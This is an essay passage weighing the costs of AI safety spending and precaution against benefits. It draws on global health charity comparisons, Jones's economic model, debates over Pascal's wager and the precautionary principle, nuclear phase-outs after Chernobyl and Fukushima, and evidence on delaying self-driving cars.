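GiveWell looks for charities that save the most lives per dollar. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the cost of saving a life at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage childhood vaccination in northern Nigeria, and $5,500 for mosquito nets. At those prices, $1.8 billion would save between 330,000 and 510,000 people, most of them young children.

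The charities could not spend $1.8 billion at the same cost per life. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) shows that $303 million, or 71 percent of the funds GiveWell directed that year, went to programmes other than its top charities. The top charities therefore received about $124 million, and $1.8 billion is nearly fifteen times that amount. But even if the average cost rose to $15,000 per life, $1.8 billion would save 120,000 people.

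Not every safety donor would otherwise have bought mosquito nets, but the original argument is most persuasive for Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, because it funds both AI safety and global health and could move money between them. Anyone certain that AI poses no danger should count the deaths that money could have prevented as a harm of its safety grants, offset by any side benefits of the research.

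People who are less certain can work out a break-even point. Extinction would kill about 8.3 billion people. At $4,500 per life, the health charities would save 400,000 people with $1.8 billion. Safety research matches that if a year's work lowers the overall chance of extinction by 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 20,000. US regulators would apply a much easier test. Counting only American lives, at $10 million each, the same spending is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 1.9 million. Safety research can therefore easily justify its cost by the standards of American public policy and still do much less good than the same money given to the health charities.

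### Deaths from lost income

Large costs can also kill people by making them poorer. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021) estimated that, for 2019, one death resulted from every $108.5 million in spending, with a range from $83.1 million to $133.8 million. According to the Mercatus Center, which published an earlier version of the work, complying with regulations lowers people's incomes, and people with lower incomes spend less on protecting their health. For example, if people put 10 cents of each extra dollar toward lowering their risk of death, and $10 million of such spending prevents one death, then $100 million of lost income causes one.

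At the middle figure, $1.8 billion of safety spending would cause about 17 deaths. Even this is probably an overestimate, because the figure is for costs that ordinary households bear. Billionaires who make grants do not cut back on medical care as a result, and the researchers who receive the money spend some of it on their health.

The estimate fits regulations and pauses better, since their costs reach workers and customers. It implies that a $100 billion measure would cause about 920 deaths and a $3 trillion pause about 28,000. A critic cannot add these deaths to the dollar cost, because the money that people no longer spend on their health is already part of the income they lost. The cutoff is also lenient, at more than ten times the $10 million value of a statistical life, so any measure that passes the break-even test for cost also passes the test based on deaths.

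### How much Jones would spend

Charles Jones offers the most detailed economic case for spending far more on safety research. He notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP when it faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent from Covid-19. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so he argues that a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody showed that 4 percent was the right amount. The evidence also differs, since hospitals were counting Covid deaths within weeks, while the probability of an AI catastrophe is still disputed.

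The $100,000 exceeds a year's output per person, about $85,000, but it pays for protecting all of a person's remaining years. Spread over 10 to 20 years, it comes to roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year, which would be the most people should pay if the money removed the whole risk.

Since it would not, Jones models a person who divides income between consumption and mitigation, which means anything that lowers the risk. The chance of extinction falls as mitigation spending, x, rises:

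δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes that share. In the baseline case, the initial risk is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and the danger comes after ten years. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that it is best to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

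| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Initial risk of 0.1% | Zero |
| Only a tenth of the risk is removable | Zero |
| A year's GDP removes a tenth of the removable risk | Zero |

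Because all of these values are uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing them at random. The initial risk varied from 0 to 2 percent, the share of that risk that could be removed from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs and zero in 33 percent. These results ignore future generations. When Jones gave some weight to one future generation, the average rose to 18.4 percent and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 15 percent.

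Fewer than 2 percent of the main runs fell between zero and 1 percent of GDP, so the answer was nearly always a great deal or nothing. The zeros therefore deserve as much attention as the average. The best spending is zero when even the first dollar brings less benefit than consuming it would. Jones gives an approximate condition for this:

ξ × T × WTP < 1

The term ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, and T is the number of years until the danger arrives. WTP is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, ξ × T × WTP is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Low risk and ineffective mitigation both reduce this product. With everything else at the baseline, the product falls below 1 when the initial risk is less than about 0.3 percent.

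Some skilled forecasters put the risk that low. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which presumably implies a smaller chance over the next ten years. By Jones's condition, a person with that view should spend nothing unless mitigation works better than in the baseline.

The high percentages also have a problem that Jones does not discuss. The March 2025 version of the model compares the cost of one year's lost consumption with the benefit of ten years' spending. The recommended 15.8 percent a year adds up to more than a year and a half of GDP over the decade. In the baseline, though, people would pay only 60 percent of one year's GDP to remove all the removable risk. Spending a full year's GDP removes only half of that risk, a reduction worth 30 percent of GDP. Counting the cost of all ten years removes T from the condition above, which lowers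 the baseline product from 3 to 0.3 and the best spending to zero. In a rough recalculation with Jones's random ranges, some spending is still optimal in only about one run in six.

This weakens the case for spending several percent of GDP, but not the case for spending much more than donors do now. Jones also gives a simpler estimate of 1.8 percent of GDP, which assumes that raising mitigation spending by 1 percent lowers the risk by one ten-thousandth of its size. The same correction reduces this estimate to 0.18 percent a year, or about $54 billion for the United States, still thirty times the current philanthropic total.

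The two methods give different results because they assume different returns to early spending. In the simpler estimate, early spending does by far the most good. This assumption fits research, where the first few hundred people can take the most promising problems. In the full model, the first billion dollars is only slightly more useful than the thousandth billion, so if the risk is low, no spending is worthwhile.

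The number of safety workers also limits how much can be spent on research. One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion, or roughly $270 million for each person in the 2025 count of safety workers, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is already the main thing keeping it from doing more. Any programme costing 1 percent of GDP would have to go far beyond research. Most of its cost might come from slower AI development, much as most of the cost of Covid came from things people stopped doing.

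### Pascal's wager and the precautionary principle

Both the break-even method and Jones's model multiply a modest probability by an enormous loss. Critics say the same reasoning can justify absurd conclusions. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite sacrifice. *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives a modern version. A mugger with no weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more than it holds. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can always name a prize large enough to make the trade worthwhile in expected value.

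James Broughel, who also co-wrote the estimate of deaths from lost income, works at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In *Rules for Robots*, he argues that policymakers should avoid Pascal's mugging and accept that they face trade-offs. He thinks existential risks deserve careful evaluation, and priority once someone has shown that they are large enough, but he complains that governments are proposing solutions before they have established whether there is a problem.

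Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, also likens the case for AI safety to Pascal's wager. He thinks the probability is close to zero, and has compared hoping to get AGI from today's methods to breeding faster and faster horses until one gives birth to a locomotive.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks it is wrong to wait for proof of harm before acting. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that serious possible harm justifies protective action before anyone has proved the harm. They argue that companies are racing to build agents that plan and act for themselves, that nobody knows how to guarantee control of such agents, and that a loss of control might be irreversible. If so, conclusive evidence could arrive only with the catastrophe.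 Bengio told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2025 that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, made the standard objection to the precautionary principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). Regulation creates risks of its own. A strict drug regulator protects patients from unsafe medicines, but other patients die waiting for safe ones. If the principle forbids any action that might cause serious harm, it forbids both approving a drug and delaying it. Sunstein argued that people miss this because they consider only some of the risks, usually the vivid or unfamiliar ones.

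Sunstein's objection defeats the claim that precaution automatically favours pausing AI, since a pause might delay a cure or a defence against a pandemic. It is a weaker objection to safety research, where the main risk is that the money and people could do more good elsewhere, which the comparison with global health already covers. Sunstein also came to support a narrower principle for catastrophic harms, provided that regulators consider the probability of the harm and the cost of preventing it, which is close to an expected-value calculation.

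Bengio rejects the comparison to Pascal's wager on the grounds that the probabilities are not tiny. Pascal's argument works for any probability above zero, and in the mugging version the mugger raises the prize to make up for his victim's doubt. By contrast, the median estimate in the large survey of AI researchers is 5 percent. An American's chance of dying on the road in a given year is only about 0.01 percent, and people don't consider seat belts a Pascal's wager. The 5 percent estimate may be badly wrong, but critics have to show that it is, not just call the argument Pascalian.

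Which probabilities are small enough to ignore is a matter of judgment. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon suggested treating anything below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy 56-year-old man had roughly that chance of dying within a day and did not worry about it. Of the estimates compared earlier, only LeCun's is below that threshold.

The table gives the chance that the dangerous-AGI world must have of being real for $1.8 billion of research to break even.

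| Cut in the danger from a year's research | With US lives at $10 million each | Compared with global health charities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 0.5% | 48% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.05% | 5% |
| 1 percentage point | 0.005% | 0.5% |

The dispute over Pascal matters little to people who put that chance at 1 percent or more, though they may still disagree about whether research is more effective than mosquito nets. The dispute begins to matter below about 0.01 percent. Someone who puts the danger at 0.008 percent and believes that research is very effective would calculate that spending is still worthwhile at the US price of a life, but would have to decide whether to trust any calculation that relies on multiplying by such a small probability.

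A stronger version of the critics' argument is that donors should consider the chance that their donation makes the difference between catastrophe and survival, which is far smaller than the chance of catastrophe. A year of research that lowers the risk by 1 in 20,000 will very probably not change the outcome, just as one vote almost never decides an election. The usual reply is to judge the programme as a whole, because many small contributions can add up to a substantial chance of success. That reply requires some reason to believe the programme is making progress, and Jones's numbers are not evidence of this because he assumed how effective the spending would be.

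### What safety research yields without the danger

Safety research has already produced a training method behind products that hundreds of millions of people use. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind worked on a basic problem in misalignment, that people often cannot write down exactly what they want a machine to do. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

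OpenAI then applied the method to language. Ouyang and colleagues described the procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022):

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. People rank several of the model's answers to the same request.
3. A second model learns to predict those rankings.
4. The first model trains further, with the predicted ranking as its reward.

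Evaluators preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used nearly the same procedure for ChatGPT, which it released later that year. The technique turned a program that continued any text into one that answered questions, which was useful whether or not superintelligence was possible.

Other work has paying customers, because companies want AI systems that do not leak private data, invent facts or obey instructions hidden in an email. Robust Intelligence, which Cisco bought in 2024, and Lakera, which Check Point agreed to buy in 2025, both protect AI systems from such attacks. Coefficient Giving recently recommended giving Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack came from Redwood, and somebody would have had to explain that attack even if no AI could ever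 threaten humanity.

Safety research needs to produce only small gains to cover its cost in dollars. If it made the $2.59 trillion that the world spends on AI 0.07 percent more productive, it would return $1.8 billion a year. It would still do much less good per dollar than the health charities, because a dollar saved by a software company helps people much less than a dollar spent on malaria medicine.

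Research can also help by showing that a danger is small. Suppose a government is considering a pause that would cost $3 trillion, and a research programme has a 1 percent chance of proving in time that the pause is unnecessary. If AGI is in fact safe, the programme is worth up to $30 billion. People who think the danger is imaginary have a reason to fund good research, since governments may otherwise act on fear.

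These benefits have limits. Companies have the most reason to fund research that is commercially valuable, so a donor who funds it may be paying for work that would have happened anyway. Theoretical work on controlling a superintelligence may produce nothing useful if superintelligence is never built.

Useful safety techniques can also speed up AI. Training from human feedback helped make chatbots popular, and their popularity attracted investment. Cappelen and colleagues describe this effect in their case against safety work. Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that the technique mattered less to commercial progress than people suppose, because simple imitation works nearly as well. If AI is safe, this acceleration is a benefit, so a critic who sees no danger cannot object both that safety research slows AI and that it made AI more useful.

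### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics also believe that warnings about extinction draw public attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, false information and threats to privacy. In a June 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was causing harm in the present. If the critics are right, safety advocacy does harm beyond the money and people it uses.

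*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They registered their plans in advance and studied 10,800 people in all. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how worried they were about various risks.

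The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, which remained the larger concern throughout. This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one AI risk means worrying less about another.

The survey is weaker evidence about governments and foundations, because their time and money are limited. A legislative committee that spends an afternoon on a bill about extinction risk cannot spend it on one about discrimination, even though voters can worry about both. Reading a few headlines in a survey also differs from following years of news coverage. To test the claim about institutions, researchers would have to check whether committees and grantmakers did less work on present harms after they took up extinction risk.

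## The retreat from nuclear power after accidents

Nuclear power is the best-measured case in which precaution may have caused more deaths than it prevented. Reactors released large amounts of radiation at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in 1986 and at Fukushima, in Japan, in 2011. Several countries then closed working reactors, which deprived people of a source of power they already used, or built fewer new ones. Coal and gas filled much of the gap, and burning them causes air pollution that kills people. Economists have tried to count the deaths that resulted from the closures.

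To count those deaths, researchers need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. Three studies estimated this in different ways, and their results are not equally reliable.

### Germany's phase-out

In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident, Germany took eight of its seventeen reactors offline. By May the government had decided to close all of them by 2022, although it had recently agreed to let the newest run into the 2030s.

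Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied the ten reactors that closed by 2017. A simple comparison of Germany before and after would have misled them, because coal became cheaper and renewable power grew quickly in the same years. They worked in four steps:

1. They trained a machine-learning model on about 4.5 million hourly records from 2015 to 2017. It learned to predict each power station's output from demand, weather, fuel costs and the availability of other stations.
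2. They used the model to estimate every station's output from 2010 to 2017, with the closures.
3. They assumed that the closed reactors would have run at 80 percent of capacity, subtracted that output from the demand on other stations, and ran the model again.
4. They converted the difference between the two runs into pollution, and the pollution into deaths, using published estimates of the harm from individual coal plants.

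The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours, imports about 10 and gas about 8. The extra pollution killed roughly 1,100 people a year. The net cost was $12.2 billion a year, which includes $8.7 billion for the lives lost and subtracts $0.2 billion for the lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste.

A second method, based on air monitors near the power stations, put the cost of the deaths lower, at $4.3 billion a year. That is about 540 deaths a year at the study's value of $7.9 million per life. In the version published in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues estimated the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Even the top of that range is below the 2020 estimate. The often-repeated figure of 1,100 deaths may therefore be too high.

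The 2020 paper also includes a break-even calculation. The phase-out would cost about $250 billion over 21 years, and the highest estimates put the cost of the Fukushima accident at about $750 billion. The closures would therefore pay for themselves only if, without them, Germany had at least a one-in-three chance of an accident that size. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the world has a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors, so its chance of such an accident over 21 years was at most about 1 percent. Even if the phase-out cost only €3 billion a year, the break-even probability would be roughly 10 percent.

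If Germany had kept its reactors open, its new wind turbines could have replaced coal instead of nuclear power. Defenders of the phase-out can point out that Germany replaced nuclear power with renewables as promised, and Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* confirms that new wind, solar and hydroelectric output more than covered the loss. A better defence is that the closures caused Germany to build renewables faster. Jarvis and colleagues tested this by assuming that the phase-out led to an extra 30 terawatt-hours of renewable output a year by 2020, and the cost fell only to $10.4 billion.

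Mark Delucchi, a research scientist at Berkeley, told Grist that everyone already knew coal was probably worse than nuclear power. He thought the more important question was how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels. His criticism of the study's scope is fair, but he was not disputing the deaths it reported.

Other estimates of the death toll vary widely. A 2025 preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, puts it at 5,800 in all. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by WePlanet, a campaign group that supports nuclear power, gives 19,200 for 2011 to 2023. WePlanet assumes that coal supplied 98 percent of the replacement power, whereas Jarvis and colleagues found that imports and gas supplied about a third.

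### Japan's electricity bills

Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima, and most stayed shut for years. Power companies replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38 percent in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied deaths from these higher prices rather than from pollution. They found that households used less electricity and more people died in very cold weather.

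Electricity prices rose more in regions that had relied much more on nuclear power. Neidell and colleagues used these regional differences to estimate how higher prices changed electricity use and the number of deaths at a given temperature. They estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold 28 percent of the population. The evacuation around the damaged plant had killed about 1,232 people. According to World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*, there were no recorded deaths directly from the accident.

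Officials also urged people to save electricity after the disaster. If those appeals were stronger in the regions that had lost the most nuclear power, the study would wrongly attribute some of the appeals' effect to prices. The shutdown would still be a cause of the deaths, though, because officials made the appeals in response to the shortage it created.

The shutdown should be compared with the future accidents it might have prevented, rather than with the evacuation, because closing reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. The risk of such accidents was presumably higher in Japan than in Germany, because Japan has far more large earthquakes and tsunamis. The evacuation was also a precaution, so the deaths it caused were partly a result of caution.

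### The reactors that nobody built after Chernobyl

Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang estimated the harm from not building nuclear reactors after Chernobyl. They extended the pre-1986 growth trend to estimate how many plants countries would have built without the accident, then compared that with how many they did build. According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, they found a shortfall of 389 plants worldwide over 38 years, almost all of it in democracies.

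They then used the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index, which converts air pollution into lost life expectancy, to estimate that each additional plant could save more than 800,000 years of life. Democracies therefore lost about 318 million years of life, 141 million of them in the United States, or about five months for each American alive today.

*The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) summarises an early draft that traces the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. The slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, which the draft presents as evidence of lobbying by energy companies. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) describes how fossil fuel companies and coal miners in the United States and Britain used the disaster to campaign against new nuclear plants. The delays also kept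 older, less safe reactors running longer, so the reaction to Chernobyl may have made another accident more likely.

The trend line is the weak point in this argument. Marginal Revolution says that Chernobyl ended nuclear construction in the United States, but American utilities had started to retreat from nuclear power more than a decade earlier. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, report that by late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine. They ordered only 11 reactors between 1975 and 1978. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than experts had predicted.

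Reactors often took about ten years to build, so many that opened in the early 1980s were started before this slump. Extending the trend in openings therefore projects a boom that American utilities had already abandoned. High costs, rather than fear, probably caused some of the 141 million lost years. The difference between democracies and other countries suggests that politics mattered too, but many democracies were also rich countries where demand for electricity was growing slowly. These problems make the largest of the three death tolls the least certain.

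### How many alarms were false?

Nuclear power is an obvious example for critics of precaution to choose, so it may not be typical. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for a European Environment Agency chapter, and collected 88 cases that critics had called overreactions to health or environmental risks.

They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if it met two conditions. A regulator must have acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown, with at least 67 percent confidence, that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four cases qualified:

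- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to destroy much of the harvest.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.
- For years the US Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to let companies kill germs in food with radiation.

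About a third of the 88 cases involved real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was unsettled. In the rest, regulators had never acted, critics had considered only one of several dangers, or protection against one risk had created another.

The swine flu case shows how a reasonable alarm can lead to a poor response. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Every new flu strain scientists knew of had caused a major epidemic. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger became clearer. Officials instead vaccinated about 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and by mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases, six of them fatal, of a rare nerve disease that seemed to be linked to the vaccine.

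Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was wrong given what scientists knew. But storing the vaccine would have had option value, because officials could have learned more before deciding whether to use it. Some officials thought distributing it after an outbreak began would take too long, so waiting was also risky.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Finding four false alarms in 88 cases is good evidence that critics use the label too freely, but it doesn't show how often precaution does net harm, because the cases are a list of complaints rather than a sample of precautionary decisions. The test also excludes overreactions to real but small dangers. Germany's phase-out wouldn't count as a false alarm, even if closing the reactors did far more harm than it prevented, because reactors can melt down.

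Hansen and Tickner do not count the American retreat from nuclear power as a false alarm, partly because costs and radioactive waste contributed to it along with accidents. They also note that the United States never formally banned new plants. These are good reasons not to blame the whole decline on fear, but they do not show that the retreat was good for people's health.

A measure to slow AI would probably stay in the unsettled group for a long time. If no catastrophe happened, that would not show whether the measure had worked, as with counterterrorism spending after September 11. AI might also not yet be powerful enough to cause one.

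### What the historical record leaves out

Successful precautions are hard to notice. If swine flu had returned in 1977 and the vaccine had stopped it, many people might have noticed only an ordinary winter and an expensive vaccination program. A list of famous overreactions therefore leaves out many of the precautions that worked.

Benefits that never arrive are also hard to see. Economists can estimate how many people would have lived longer if a utility had finished a reactor in 1995, because they know roughly how much a coal plant pollutes, but they have no similar way to count the patients who would have survived with a medicine that nobody invented.

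The choice of cases can bias the record in either direction. The European Environment Agency's first volume on early warnings contained only cases in which people had ignored a danger, while most of the 88 alleged false alarms came from books that collected examples of the opposite mistake. A fairer study would list warnings as experts made them, then track every one, including the forgotten ones.

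Even that study could not include a warning of human extinction that came true, because no one would be left to record it. The lack of a true extinction warning in the past is therefore very weak evidence that the next one will be false.

### Reactors and AI

The harm from slowing AI, like the harm from closing reactors, would fall mostly on people whom nobody could identify. No German death certificate lists a reactor closure as the cause. In a 2015 survey, more than 81 percent of German residents supported the phase-out. If a pause delayed a cancer drug or safer automated cars, its victims would be just as hard to identify, and voters might underestimate the harm for the same reason.

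An industry is also slow to recover after a shutdown. By 2019, eight years after Fukushima, Japan had restarted only nine reactors. Some opponents of an AI pause fear that it would become permanent. AI companies might recover faster than reactor builders because they could keep their trained models and published research, but skilled teams could still break up and investors could leave.

The harm from closing reactors depends heavily on what replaces them. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated the closure of every American nuclear plant. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear phase-out would increase pollution deaths, says study* reports that pollution would kill another 5,200 people in a year if fossil fuels filled the gap. The number would fall to 260 with the renewable power expected by 2030, according to S&P Global (2023).

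A pause on training more powerful AI would usually leave people with the tools and treatments they already had, so it would be more like not building new reactors than closing old ones. The loss could still be enormous, but researchers would have to estimate it from inventions that do not exist, whereas Jarvis and colleagues could use hourly records from power stations.

The comparison fails most clearly on the size and likelihood of the danger. Reactors have run for long enough to give a rough accident rate, and even a terrible accident has a limited cost. At the upper estimate of $750 billion for Fukushima, Germany's $250 billion programme had to prevent a one-in-three chance of such a disaster to break even. By the earlier calculation, the extinction of the American population would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. A measure with the same cost as Germany's would break even if it cut the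 chance of that loss by about 1 in 14,000.

Nobody knows whether an AI pause would achieve even that, since AI has no comparable accident record. The German study can show that fear of a known risk led to an expensive mistake, but not that fear of AI is exaggerated. Critics of a pause therefore need separate evidence that the danger is very unlikely or that the pause would not reduce it.

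## Self-driving cars and the cost of waiting

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison than reactors because the delayed technology is itself AI. Researchers can also estimate the harm from waiting, because police records show how often human drivers hurt people.

### A forecast from 2017

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. The next year, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the policy research institute RAND studied how safe driverless cars should be before consumers may use them. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares allowing the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

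The model behind the study estimates yearly deaths with and without automated cars. Users supply the assumptions, such as how much people drive, how quickly they switch to automated cars and how quickly those cars improve. Kalra and Groves (2017) stress in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict adoption or improvement, so they ran it on 500 different futures.

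Allowing the cars at 10 percent could save thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). In the short term the permissive policy did better in nearly all the futures, and in the long term it did better in every one. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios in detail:

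| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars reach consumers | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time from launch until 80% of miles are automated | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths. Part of the reason is that the cars improve through driving, as developers learn from each new road, storm or odd manoeuvre. But in these two scenarios, that experience makes the cars nearly perfect only five years sooner. Most of the additional deaths occur because people replace their cars slowly, and under the strict policy they start switching to self-driving cars twenty years later.

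Waiting did little harm only in futures where the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle start-up, and said he had no influence on the report.

### What happened instead

Consumers could not buy a driverless car in 2020. The technology reached the public as robotaxis, mainly from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about as far as Americans collectively drive in 45 minutes.

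Adoption has therefore been far slower than in RAND's early scenario, but safety improved sooner. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, which found 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. At least one company has come close to what RAND thought implausible, a large safety gain with only a small fleet. Waymo still needed public roads to achieve this, but a rule that allowed small fleets and required a 75 percent improvement before expansion might have delayed Waymo very little while protecting people from less safe cars.

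### Waymo's crash record

The table compares Waymo's crashes through June 2026 with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag release in any vehicle | About 440 | 80 | 82% |
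| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's own researchers did this analysis, using methods they had published in a peer-reviewed journal and crash reports that anyone can download. They built the human benchmark as follows:

1. They took police crash records and traffic estimates from the places where Waymo operates.
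2. They kept only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, leaving out freeways.
3. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes.
4. They raised the human figure for all injury crashes, because federal researchers estimate that drivers fail to report 32 percent of them to the police.

The last step favours Waymo, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, rather than 82. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments don't include this correction.

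The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars, so Waymo's record does not show how its cars compare with a careful driver. An insurance study partly fills this gap. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features.

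The best outside check on Waymo's safety figures comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the written account of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Counting only the crashes that met that standard, Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent below that of human drivers. Jergler (2026), in *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, reports that the study covered 50 million driverless miles and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

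Even this check depends on mileage figures from Waymo. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the distance their cars drive. Waymo volunteers its mileage, but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates, and Waymo's good record is no evidence that their cars are safe.

Waymo has not yet driven far enough to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the American average of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, only about three deaths would be expected over the distance Waymo has driven, so luck could account for a good record. According to *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a car would have to drive 300 million miles (482 million kilometres) without a fatal crash to show with 99 percent confidence that it is safer than a human driver. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, at least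 on the snow-free city streets where Waymo collected its data.

### The price of one year

Suppose that 1,000 people a year suffer serious injuries on a city's roads. Automated cars could take over 10 percent of the miles, and they cause 95 percent fewer serious injuries per mile. The injuries they would prevent in a year are:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 95

A rule that keeps the cars out for that year allows 95 serious injuries that the cars would have prevented, or 80 if the true reduction is 80 percent.

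This understates the harm if the delay also postpones later growth in the automated share. Suppose that share would have been 10 percent in the first year, 20 in the second, and so on up to 50 percent, where it stays. Starting a year late leaves the city 10 percentage points short in each of five years, or 50 points in all. The one-year delay then results in 1,000 × 0.50 × 0.95 = 475 additional serious injuries, spread over five years.

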